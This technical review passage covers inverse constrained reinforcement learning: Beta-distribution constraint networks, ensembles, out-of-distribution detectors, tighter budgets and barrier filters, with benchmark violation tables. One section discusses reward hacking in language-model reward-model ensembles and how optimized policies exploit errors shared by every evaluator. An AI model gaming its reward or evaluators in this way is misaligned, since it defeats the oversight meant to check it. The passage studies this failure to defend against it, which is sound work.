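The objective in Liu and colleagues' paper limits only the expected cost, although they attribute their results to the agent having to satisfy all the sampled constraints, which would be a form of worst-case caution. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) also describe the method as using the mean constraint, and note that the mean does not account for confidence.

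### Violation rates in the benchmark

The benchmark has five simulated robots and a simulated car. Three of the robots must not move backward past $x=-3$, and a swimming robot must not move forward past $x=0.5$. The fifth task is to balance a pole on a cart. Its reward rises tenfold as the cart moves from $x=0$ to $x=-0.01$, but positions at $x \le -0.015$ are forbidden, so the permitted strip with the highest reward is only 0.005 units wide.

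The car drives through 3,041 scenarios that Liu and colleagues cut from recordings of German highways. It must either stay below 40 meters per second or keep a gap of at least 20 meters. They also tried gaps of 40 and 60 meters, but even an agent that knew the rule then learned to leave the road often to keep its distance.

The table shows how many test runs broke the true constraint, in percent.

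| Task | Imitation-based | Binary classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Car, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Car, gap | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

The variational method has lower violation rates than Anwar and colleagues' method in six of the seven tasks. On HalfCheetah, the difference is large, but the variation between runs of Anwar and colleagues' method is 24 percentage points. On the highway, the difference is 7 to 10 points, and the variation between runs is 12 to 17 points.

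The imitation-based method, which works like GAIL-Constraint, breaks the highway rules least often, but it leaves the road far more often than the others and earns much less reward. Its low violation rate doesn't reflect the road departures because that rate counts only violations of the rules chosen for measurement.

These results provide little evidence about regions outside the training coverage. Each policy was trained alongside its constraint network, and the tests used the same environment and reward as training. Liu and colleagues also chose constraints that an unconstrained agent would break, so the early policies should have produced many nominal trajectories in the forbidden areas. The lower violation rates are real, but they could come from better estimates inside the data, so they don't show that the network is uncertain elsewhere.

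On 7-by-7 grids, where the learned constraint can be compared with the true one cell by cell, the learned forbidden set was usually too large. Most methods still produced policies that matched the expert's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the terms meant to keep constraints small have a limited effect.

They also added forbidden steps to 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstration trajectories. Violation rates rose significantly. The method of Anwar and colleagues held up best, but it also got much worse at 80 percent. A wide distribution doesn't protect against this, because forbidden states appear as permitted in the demonstrations themselves.

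### Using a low quantile

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 percent. They also use a Beta distribution, but over the feasibility of a whole trajectory, which they illustrate as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. At 90 percent confidence, they take the distribution's 10 percent quantile instead of its mean, so the true fraction exceeds the chosen value with 90 percent probability. The learned cost is one minus that value.

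| Parameters | Average cost | Cost at 70% confidence | Cost at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 and 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With a budget of 0.1, the average doesn't distinguish the first two rows. Both pass at 70 percent confidence, but the second fails at 90 percent. The last row has no evidence either way and every fraction is equally likely, so its cost is high at both confidence levels.

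The network compares a new trajectory with each demonstration. Each comparison adds at most one unit to each parameter of the distribution, as if it were a fraction of a data point. More demonstrations can therefore narrow the distribution, which can loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues ran the benchmark's tasks with random noise added to the robots' movements, and repeated each experiment 50 times. At 70 percent confidence, the violation rate fell below 30 percent for every robot except the pendulum. For the Walker robot at 80 percent confidence, the rate fell below 20 percent with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations gave more reward. Raising the confidence from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward.

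This lets the user adjust the trade-off, which the earlier methods didn't allow. If the policy gets too little reward at the desired confidence, that can also be a sign that more demonstrations are needed. But as in the grid with cells A and B, more demonstrations of the same task may add no information about the places that matter for the next task.

Having 70 percent confidence that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one does not guarantee a violation rate below 30 percent, because that rate depends on what a particular policy does. A single constraint that is slightly too loose could lead a policy to break the rule on every trip.

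The confidence also applies to each trajectory separately, while the policy chooses among many. Suppose each of ten routes independently has a 10 percent chance of being assigned too low a cost. There is then a 65 percent chance that at least one route's cost is too low, and optimization favors such routes. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not guarantee against violations.

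### Uncertainty far from the data

Both methods work as intended only if the network outputs a wide distribution where it lacks data, but their training objectives don't ensure this. In the variational method, the term that pulls the output towards the prior is a sum over states and actions in the data, so the prior has no direct influence at cell B in the grid, which no trajectory visited. The regularizer of Anwar and colleagues has the same gap.

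The architecture can even push the network towards certainty. The variational method computes each parameter as $\log(1+e^f)$, where $f$ is one of the network's two outputs. With ReLU activations, each $f$ eventually becomes linear along a straight line away from the data. The variance of a Beta distribution with mean $m$ is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+1}$$

If either output rises along the line, the sum of the parameters grows without limit and the variance shrinks to zero. If neither rises, one usually falls faster than the other, so the mean approaches 0 or 1 and the variance again shrinks to zero. The exceptions are lines along which both outputs level off or both fall at the same rate. Far enough from the data, the network's predicted variance will therefore usually be close to zero, whether or not its prediction is correct. The distance at which this happens depends on the slopes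 and may lie outside a robot's state space.

The confidence-aware network avoids unlimited growth because each demonstration adds at most one unit to a parameter. Ideally, each demonstration would add zero for an unfamiliar trajectory, which would give the last row of the table above. But the network learns its comparisons from the demonstrations and the nominal trajectories, so its output for a very different trajectory is again extrapolation.

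Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested how well the predicted probabilities match reality, using 250 permitted and 250 forbidden trajectories for each robot. Their method had a smaller error than the variational method on four robots and a similar error on the pendulum. The error is averaged over all 500 trajectories, so it doesn't show how large the error is on unfamiliar ones.

Research on inferring physical parameters from measurements offers a reason to prefer several networks over one. *Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) trains generative models for this task. When the true parameters lie outside the training domain, a single model's predicted variance can still be low, while independently trained models disagree with each other. The paper therefore uses disagreement to decide when more training data is needed. Constraint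 networks are a different kind of model, but they also have to extrapolate from incomplete data.

### What disagreement measures

The standard argument for ensembles treats the members as samples from all the hypotheses that fit the data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, calls the variance of an ensemble's predictions a good indicator of epistemic uncertainty for this reason. Ideally, the members would be sampled from Chou and colleagues' collection of all constraints that fit the demonstrations. If five members were random draws from that collection, about half would typically mark cell B as forbidden.

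*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that independently trained networks aren't such samples. In a linear model, training leaves some directions of the weights untouched because the data don't constrain them. The members differ in those directions only because their starting weights did. If $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights and $\tau$ the scale that a Bayesian would assign to the unknown weights, the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of

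$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2$$

This factor can be arbitrarily large or small. If the training objective fully determines the prediction, the ensemble members agree even when the data do not determine the answer.

A value such as $k=2$ therefore means little without the details of the training. If smaller initial weights cut the spread on route C to a third of its original value, the pessimistic cost falls from 0.15 to 0.08, and C passes even though the data and $k$ are unchanged.

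### Errors that all members share

Researchers have tested ensembles more thoroughly on reward models for language models. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared optimizing an ensemble's mean reward, its lowest reward, and its mean reward minus a penalty for disagreement among members. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists these three as the basic options and describes later attempts to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In one design, members share most of the network but have separate final layers. In another, each member has a small set of extra weights throughout the network, and this version protected better against reward hacking in a comparison. This may be because members that share fewer weights can make more varied errors.

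Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) asked where differences between ensemble members should come from. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles were more robust to optimization when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final training stage. Some reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because every member had the same weakness. Gleave and Irving (2022) started all their ensemble members from one language model and found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error.

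The arithmetic of averaging explains why. Suppose each of $M$ members has an error with standard deviation $s$, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = s^2(1-\rho)$$

Adding members shrinks only the second part of the first expression. The shared part, $s^2\rho$, remains regardless of ensemble size and doesn't appear in the disagreement.

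In the earlier example with ten routes of true cost 0.5, a single network with $s=0.2$ had a 21 percent chance of letting at least one route pass a budget of 0.1. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces this chance to about 4 in 100,000, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is still 17 percent. Estimating the error from the networks' disagreement then gives about 0.06, while the real error of their average is about 0.19.

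*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking and derives how fast the benefit grows with the number of models. The theorem assumes the models are draws from one distribution, for example separate training runs. Averaging them cancels out whatever varies from run to run, but if every run learns the same false rule, a larger ensemble reproduces that rule more precisely.

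Optimization can also exploit errors that only some members make. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes policies that maximize an ensemble's mean reward and quickly find answers that only some members overrate. The same happens with costs on Route C, where one of the five members predicts 0.15 but the other four bring the mean down to 0.05. The worst-case variant would catch this, so a policy would have to find a route that all five members get wrong.

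Using more diverse models may not be enough to prevent such routes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the mistakes of many language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy. A preliminary analysis suggests that switching architectures may not help much.

Some penalties don't need an ensemble. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features in a single reward model point in directions that the model's initial training examples barely covered. The penalty measures distance from those examples rather than disagreement between models, so it can flag an answer even if every member of an ensemble would rate it highly.

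### Ensembles for constraint networks

Besides their starting point, members of a constraint ensemble would share the same demonstrations, assumed reward and model of the expert. If they trained in the same loop, they would also share the same nominal trajectories. If their only inputs were the x and y coordinates, they could all classify a dangerous speed as safe.

The preference for few constraints is another source of agreement among ensemble members. On the grid, a term that rewards high feasibility can push every member's output up around the middle row. If the networks generalize this to the row above, they will all mark cell B as permitted. Resampling the demonstrations for each member wouldn't help, because none of them contains information about B.

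Separate loops with different random seeds would provide more variety, since their policies might explore different places. But every nominal policy would have the same incentive to avoid route C.

Liu and colleagues survey 18 methods and list none as an ensemble of independently trained constraint networks. The closest is Xu and Liu's method, which compares random variants of one network during training. Liu and colleagues call the influence of epistemic uncertainty a critical problem for the field. They point to offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from fixed datasets and researchers already use uncertainty estimates and conservative value estimates.

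The best evidence for trying ensembles here is still the two-room grid of McKinney and colleagues, where averaging removed the failures, presumably because the networks' errors differed. An experiment on constraints would have to include errors that all the networks share, such as missing a second forbidden zone beyond the states that the expert and the nominal policies visited.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, instead build caution into the value of each action, which combines the expected reward with an assessment of how safe the states are. They describe the aim as balancing caution against following high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps, and report that the method compares well with existing ICRL algorithms. The same balance determines whether a policy takes E or stays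 on A.

### A tighter budget

A simpler way to add caution is to lower the budget. In the four-route example, a budget of 0.04 rejects C and E, whose mean cost is 0.05, and keeps A. It rejects C even if all five ensemble members predict 0.05 for it, in which case the ensemble penalty fails.

But a lower budget makes the policy more cautious everywhere, even where the network has data. Suppose A is a long road whose many small costs add up to 0.06, with all ensemble members in agreement. A budget of 0.04 then rejects both A and C, whereas the original budget and a penalty with $k=2$ reject only C. If the false-safe error is large enough that C's learned cost is 0.01, no budget can exclude C and keep A.

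*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested very tight budgets in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots navigate around hazards. The agents observed the true cost, so the constraint contained no errors. Even so, two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method like the one in ICRL, kept violating the constraint when the budget was zero. The average cost hovered around the limit instead of staying below it.

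They then set the budget to $-0.1$ and $-1$, which no policy can meet because costs are never negative. CPO came close to zero violations at $-0.1$ and reached zero at $-1$, but its reward dropped sharply. When the policy is over budget, CPO updates it only to reduce cost, and with a negative budget the policy is always over budget. The Lagrangian method behaved much as it had with a budget of zero. He and colleagues explain that a negative limit applies about the same penalty at every update, so it doesn't make the policy more cautious in any particular place.

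Changing the cost itself worked better for the Lagrangian method. When He and colleagues gave the robot a cost for every step towards the nearest hazard, that method came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward, while CPO again lost reward. They then searched automatically for an extra cost function, a network with only 41 parameters. The search starts with 50 random candidates, trains agents with each, keeps the best tenth and varies them. Agents trained with the resulting cost reached zero violations and earned about as much reward as the baselines.

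The search ranks candidates by how often the trained agents break the true constraint. In ICRL, it could rank them only by the learned constraint, and a candidate that led the policy to C would look as safe as one that led it to E.

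## Detecting unfamiliar states and keeping the policy out of them

When all ensemble members underestimate the cost of route C, a penalty for disagreement can't exclude it. But the training data contain no trip through C, and out-of-distribution detection can use this kind of evidence. A detector scores how unfamiliar a new state or action is relative to a dataset. The score can be based on the distance to the nearest recorded states, the probability that a model of the data assigns to the new state, or the disagreement of an ensemble.

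Engineers can use the score to label unfamiliar states as forbidden when they fit the constraint. A false alarm then makes the constraint too strict for everyone who reuses it. Engineers can also penalize the policy during training for entering unfamiliar states, in which case a false alarm lowers the policy's reward. Or they can block actions at run time, where a false alarm interrupts a permitted movement and a miss lets the robot carry out a forbidden one.

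The result also depends on which data the detector uses. Compared with the demonstrations, routes B, C and E are all unfamiliar, since the expert took only A. Only C and E are unfamiliar compared with the training coverage, because early nominal policies took B. Detecting C and E is enough for someone reusing a frozen constraint, since B already has a learned cost of 0.95, but they need the nominal trajectories as well as the network. Like the ensemble penalty, the detector can't distinguish C from E with either dataset.

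The detector also needs a threshold, which can be chosen using familiar data alone. If 99 percent of held-out familiar states score below it, a run of 1,000 familiar steps will produce about ten false alarms. But estimating how many forbidden states the detector misses requires examples of those states.

### Labeling distant states as forbidden

The memory-replay method from the section on retraining assumes that every permitted state has the same chance of being demonstrated. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, call this assumption potentially unrealistic and replace it with a measure of distance. In each round, their method works as follows:

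1. Run the current policy and keep the trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations.
2. For each state on them, compute the average distance to the $k$ nearest demonstrated states, with $k$ between 1 and 3.
3. Label the state as forbidden if this distance exceeds a threshold $d_r$. The policy's other states get no label.
4. Train the feasibility network to separate the labeled states, including those from earlier rounds, from the demonstrations.

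Because every labeled state is at least $d_r$ away from the demonstrations, the boundary can be too far from them. To correct this, the method labels one more state from each trajectory, the one closest to the states already labeled.

The threshold is a guess about how far the expert stayed from the obstacle. Peng and Billard used 0.12 for a robot arm moving in two dimensions and 0.03 for one moving in three. With a threshold of zero, nearly every state the expert didn't visit would count as forbidden. If the threshold is too high, an obstacle can be missed completely. For example, if demonstrations pass close by on both sides of a wall thinner than $2d_r$, no point inside the wall is far enough from them to get a label.

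Choosing a threshold is harder when the state mixes positions, angles and speeds. For the HalfCheetah robot, each of the 18 state variables was first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The threshold of 2.6 then came from assuming that about 80 percent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. If only 40 percent had been forbidden, at least half of the "forbidden" labels would have been wrong.

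The rule restricts only the robot's position, but the distance weights all 18 variables equally. A robot that is two standard deviations into forbidden ground, in an otherwise familiar posture, has a distance of 2 and is not labeled forbidden. But a robot on permitted ground that differs from the demonstrations by one standard deviation in each of eight other variables has a distance of $\sqrt 8$, or about 2.8, and is labeled forbidden. Even so, the method recovered the forbidden region better than the other methods compared and had the second-lowest violation rate.

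The most detailed results come from the three-dimensional task, where the arm must avoid tall cylinders after ten demonstrations. Peng and Billard compared an ordinary constrained policy with one that rotates a fixed velocity command away from the learned boundary, and ran each 15 times.

| | Constrained policy | Steered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the forbidden region that the network found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
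| Share of the region it marked that was truly forbidden | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps that broke the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

More than half of the region that the network marked as forbidden was actually permitted. One likely reason is that the reward filter works on whole trajectories. A trajectory that earns extra reward by crossing a forbidden spot may also cross permitted places that the expert never visited, and the method labels those as forbidden too if they are far enough from where the expert went. The policies were still very safe. In theory, the steered policy never enters the learned forbidden region. If that held in the simulation, its few violations came from false-safe errors, where the network marked forbidden places as permitted.

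They also tested a limit on the arm's velocity, using 30 demonstrations. The policy broke the limit in 3.5 percent of steps, compared with 28.1 percent for Anwar and colleagues' method. A variant that replaced distance with probability under a model of the demonstrations did worse in the obstacle tasks, possibly because there were too few demonstrations to fit the model well.

The distance test applies only to states that a nominal policy visited. No nominal policy takes route C in the original task, so C never gets a score. The detector can exclude C only if it keeps running after the constraint is frozen.

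### A penalty for moving away from the data

A learner with only a fixed dataset and no simulator can't check what a new policy would do. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduces ICSDICE for this setting. ICSDICE looks for policies that earn more reward than the expert, and in each one it assigns a cost to at least one action that the expert never took.

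The search must not rely on behavior that the data say nothing about. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the method therefore solves

$$\max_\rho\; \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s,a)] - \beta_r\, D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho^O) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le 0$$

where $\rho$ is an occupancy that some policy can produce and $\rho^O$ is the occupancy in the dataset. The divergence $D_f$ is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The weight $\beta_r$ takes the place of a threshold.

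Suppose a dataset for the new task has 99 trips on A and one on C, and the learned constraint permits A, C and E, although C is actually forbidden. If $D_f$ is the KL divergence and we treat each trip as a single choice, the best policy takes each route with a probability proportional to $\rho^O e^{r/\beta_r}$. It takes C on 17 percent of trips with $\beta_r=1$ and on 80 percent with $\beta_r=0.5$. Whatever the weight, the penalty stops it from taking E, which is actually permitted, because E isn't in the data.

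This can easily happen in offline ICRL because the dataset deliberately includes behavior that may break the constraint, so that the learner has something to contrast with the expert. A policy that stays near the data can therefore still be unsafe. If the learned constraint wrongly marks a state as safe and the training data covers that state, a detector for unfamiliar states won't flag it.

Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovers constraints accurately and outperforms other methods. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results when they reran it as a baseline for their own method, which uses reward instead of distance. Their method varies the expert's actions in a learned model of the environment and marks the variations that would earn more reward. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, divided by their union, averaged 0.43 for ICSDICE and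 0.71 for their method. Zhang and colleagues counted the 15 percent of each map with the highest learned cost as forbidden, so part of the error may come from that cutoff.

They then gave each map to a planner that finds a path to the goal through the cells the map permits. The table shows the planner's total reward and, in brackets, the share of steps that broke the true constraint.

| Maze | True map | Quan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
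|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2 (1.8%) | −45.8 (17.4%) | −55.6 (4.2%) |
| Wide | −70.2 (3.2%) | −63.4 (20.0%) | −68.5 (8.5%) |
| Disk | −48.5 (0.0%) | −47.1 (14.0%) | −48.3 (8.0%) |
| Zigzag | −68.3 (6.0%) | −56.4 (20.9%) | −62.4 (9.3%) |

In every maze, the planner earned more reward with a learned map than with the true one, and it broke the true constraint more often. This looks like constraint exploitation. The planner uses a frozen map and has no divergence penalty. The controller that follows the planned path also causes some violations by cutting corners, even with the true map, but these account for at most 6 percent of steps.

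### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that limiting how far a policy can diverge from the data can conflict with the safety constraint. If half of the data come from an unsafe policy, a policy forced to match the data will reproduce some unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe half solves that problem but also removes high-reward steps that a safe policy could have used.

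Their method checks only whether the data make an action plausible, without requiring the policy to match the data. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. For each state and action, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and training keeps this distribution close to a standard normal. An action counts as unfamiliar if the KL divergence between the two distributions reaches a threshold $d$.

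The cost critic then raises its predictions for unfamiliar actions until they average 1.5 times the budget. The reward critic, which predicts future reward, treats all reward after an action as zero if the action's predicted cost is over budget. This penalizes the action only because the paper assumes that rewards are never negative. In the grid with cells A and B, where every move has a reward of −1, a future reward of zero would be higher than that of any real route.

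The tests used three simulated robots that had to limit their motor torque. Each dataset had two million steps, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. The new method kept within the limit and earned more reward than two standard offline methods with an added cost penalty. Its total cost was sometimes well below the limit. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the detector wrongly flagging familiar actions, which the policy then avoided unnecessarily. They suggest using a better detector.

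The detector checks only actions, and only in states from the dataset. At a familiar junction, it can flag the turn onto route C. But if a gust of wind pushes the robot onto C, the robot is in a state that neither critic was trained on. The dataset also records the true cost of every step, whereas in ICRL the critic would have to use the learned cost. If the learned cost made a false-safe error on a forbidden action, that action would look both familiar and low-cost.

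Researchers are still looking for a good balance between safety, reward and closeness to the data, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe as competing objectives in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a model to continue recorded trajectories and add a penalty based on predicted reward and cost. They report better results than earlier methods on 38 benchmark tasks, and the policy can adapt to a different cost limit without retraining.

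### Capping the value of unfamiliar states

SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, penalizes unfamiliar states without inferring a constraint. It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish demonstrated states from the policy's states. The discriminator outputs the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. SafeQIL uses this probability to weight the two parts of each update rather than applying a fixed threshold. One part uses the task reward and has weight $\phi(s)$, and the other uses a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$ and has weight $1-\phi(s)$. Before weighting, the penalty's magnitude is 0.7 at $\phi=0.5$ and 4.6 at $\phi=0.01$.

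The method also limits the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states. It looks up a similar demonstrated state and lowers the action's value if it exceeds the value of the expert's action there. (The text describes this as the closest state, but the printed formula selects the one with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar.) An unfamiliar shortcut therefore can't be valued much higher than the demonstrated route, even if its predicted reward is very high.

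Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 demonstrations per task from people steering a simulated robot with a keyboard. They trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the true cost.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | Imitation | Variational | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 7.2 / 45 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 |
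| Drive in a circle | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 11.9 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | 0.1 / 98 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | 0.8 / 88 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL violated the constraints less than imitation did in all four tasks but earned less reward in three of them. In every task except driving in a circle, it also earned less than the human demonstrators, who had no violations. Pessimism about unfamiliar states made the policy safer than one trained without a constraint, but it prevented most of the improvement in reward that reinforcement learning could have made over the demonstrations.

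In the goal-reaching task, the cost rose from 34 to 45 and the reward fell from 5.3 to 1.1 without the penalty for unfamiliar states. Without the cap, the average cost was lower, at 29, but varied more between seeds. With only three seeds, the greater variation is weak evidence that the cap helps.

More demonstrations didn't help either, and overall the methods got worse with two, four and eight times as many. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human demonstrators changed their strategy between recording sessions, so the larger datasets contained conflicting actions for similar states. A larger dataset makes more states familiar, but the learner still has to work out what the expert would do in them.

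The discriminator has the same weakness that Peng and Billard found in the binary classifier. If the policy visits a state as often as the expert does, the discriminator's ideal output is 0.5. Even if the policy imitated the expert perfectly, half the weight of each update would therefore still go to treating its states as unfamiliar. Training on the demonstrations offsets this because those updates use the full task reward.

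### Blocking actions at run time

A filter can check each action just before the robot takes it, but if it only checks whether the current state is unfamiliar, it may intervene too late. In the earlier example of the car and the wall, a detector would correctly flag the car at 30 meters, because no safe driver gets that close at that speed, but the car could no longer stop in time. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, make this objection to methods that only estimate how likely a state or action is. Their filter is meant to keep the system in states from which it can stay within the data.

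Castañeda and colleagues use the same barrier condition as Yang and Sibai, with a function $B$ that is positive in safe states, but they have no learned constraint to label the states. They have only safe demonstrations, so they create their own contrasting examples:

1. Train a model that gives the probability of each action in a demonstrated state.
2. Draw random actions in demonstrated states and keep those with a probability below a threshold.
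3. Use a model of the system's dynamics to predict where each of these actions leads after one time step, and label that state as unsafe.

The barrier network learns positive values for demonstrated states and negative values for the predicted ones. A third term in the training objective makes the barrier condition hold for every demonstrated action, so the filter doesn't block what the experts did.

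The threshold in the second step determines how strict the filter is. If it is too high, the filter learns to block actions that are merely uncommon, even though they can lead to ordinary states. For example, a driver who changes lanes in an unusual place may end up where many other drivers have been. The training objective then pushes $B$ up because the state is in the demonstrations and down because a rare action led to it.

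The method also requires that no demonstration contain a state from which failure is inevitable, even if the failure would happen only after the recording ends. Otherwise, the filter learns to permit that state. The demonstrations don't have to be optimal and can come from different tasks, which makes them easier to collect than demonstrations for ICRL.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks in which the system is controlled using only camera images, taken from above in one task and from the system's own point of view in the other. They report that the filter kept the system much closer to the demonstrations and made it considerably safer. A true barrier function guarantees that the system stays in the safe set, but training only encourages a network to meet the required conditions at sampled states. The filter also takes compressed images as input, so it won't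 react to a new kind of obstacle if the compression network gives that obstacle the same code as an empty road.

### Searching for the detector's mistakes

Every detector here except the plain distance measure is a trained network, so it also has to extrapolate outside its training data. The distance measure doesn't extrapolate, but like a constraint network, it can't detect a dangerous speed if its only inputs are the x and y coordinates.

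These mistakes matter more if the policy trains against the detector. As with errors in the learned cost, the more forbidden routes a policy can try, the more likely it is to find one that the detector misses. A policy that trains with a run-time filter switched on can likewise learn which forbidden actions the filter permits.

SafeQIL partly corrects for this by updating its discriminator as the policy trains. If the policy keeps returning to a state that isn't in the demonstrations, the discriminator learns to classify that state as unfamiliar. Retraining provides the same correction in ICRL, and in both methods the correction stops when training ends. Xu and colleagues train their autoencoder once, before the policy, so their policy optimizes against a fixed detector throughout training.

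### Combining safe demonstrations into a safe set

The method of Lindner and colleagues needs no learned detector, because it accepts only policies whose average features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. Let $F(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted totals of features such as time spent near an obstacle, and let $\lambda_k$ be the non-negative weights of the mixture, which sum to 1. If the cost is linear in the features, with unknown weights $w$, then

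$$\text{expected cost of } \pi = w\cdot F(\pi) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, w\cdot F(\pi_k) \le \sum_k \lambda_k\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon$$

The inequality holds because each demonstrated policy is within the budget. The learner does not need the value of $w$. The accepted set is called an inner approximation because it lies entirely inside the true safe set. It has no false-safe errors if every demonstrated policy is safe, the cost is linear in the features, and the totals are accurate for the environment where the new policy will run.

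The assumption about features is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the rule is never to exceed 40 meters per second, and the only feature is average speed. One demonstrated driver averages 20 and another 40. A policy that stands still half the time and drives at 60 the other half averages 30, so the method accepts it. A feature for time spent above 40 would fix this, but choosing that feature requires already knowing roughly what the rule is.

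In a finite environment, one can use a separate feature for each state-action pair. Every cost is then linear in the features, but the accepted policies can only be mixtures of the demonstrated behavior. Liu and colleagues say the method automatically rejects a policy that goes where no demonstration went. This is true with such detailed features, but not with a feature like average speed.

The safe set also limits how much reward a policy can gain. If the new task's reward is linear in the same features, no weighted average of the demonstrated policies earns more than the best one of them, so the learner can do no better than copy that policy. With only demonstrations of route A, it stays on A and earns 10, although E would earn 12. Liu and colleagues warn that this restriction can make the learner perform very poorly on new tasks. They contrast it with the method of Kim, Swamy and colleagues,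 which also uses the experts' rewards and a set of candidate constraints that is assumed to contain the true one. This gives the learner a basis for permitting behavior that nobody demonstrated, but if the true constraint isn't among the candidates, the learner can again make false-safe errors.

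## Collecting and generating data where the constraint is uncertain

An uncertainty penalty makes a policy cautious, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. In the four-route example with five networks, the penalized policy stays on A and earns 10 on every trip. After a thousand trips the networks disagree about C and E as much as before, because no trip went near either route. A single reliable observation that E is permitted would let the policy earn 12 per trip from then on. Evidence that C is forbidden would correct the false-safe error, whereas the penalty only keeps the policy off C.

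Only some kinds of new data can provide such evidence. Generated trajectories add no new information about the rule because they come from data the learner already has. Exploration can reveal a violation if it finds a route that earns more reward than the expert's. New demonstrations add only safe behavior, but they reveal a violation indirectly when the expert gives up reward to avoid something. Only a person labeling trajectories can tell the learner directly that one of them broke the rule.

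### Generating trajectories

Xu and Liu call their method UAICRL, for uncertainty-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning. It measures what the constraint network doesn't know by using dropout, which switches off random units so that each pass through the network gives a slightly different output. Let $p_m$ be the feasibility of a trajectory in pass $m$ of $M$, $\bar p$ the average over all passes, and $H$ the entropy, which is 1 bit at a feasibility of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The mutual information is then

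$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M H[p_m]$$

The mutual information estimates how much the network would learn from the trajectory's true label. If two passes give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero if both passes give 0.5 or both give 0.95. Like the spread of an ensemble, it misses any error that all the passes share.

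Xu and Liu want to make this quantity small. They treat the first entropy as a property of the dataset and try to reduce it by adding generated trajectories. The second goes into the training objective of the constraint network:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log\zeta_m(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nominal}}[\log\zeta_m(\tau)] + \alpha H[\zeta_m(\bar\tau)]\Big)$$

Both averages include generated trajectories, $\bar\tau$ is an unfamiliar trajectory, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy term. That term pulls every pass towards 0.5 on unfamiliar trajectories, so the network can reduce its measured uncertainty without learning anything. A learned cost of 0.5 is far above the budget of $10^{-8}$ used in the paper's experiments, so this would at least be cautious. But the paper describes the unfamiliar trajectories as products of the policy's own exploration, and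 no nominal policy has a reason to explore C.

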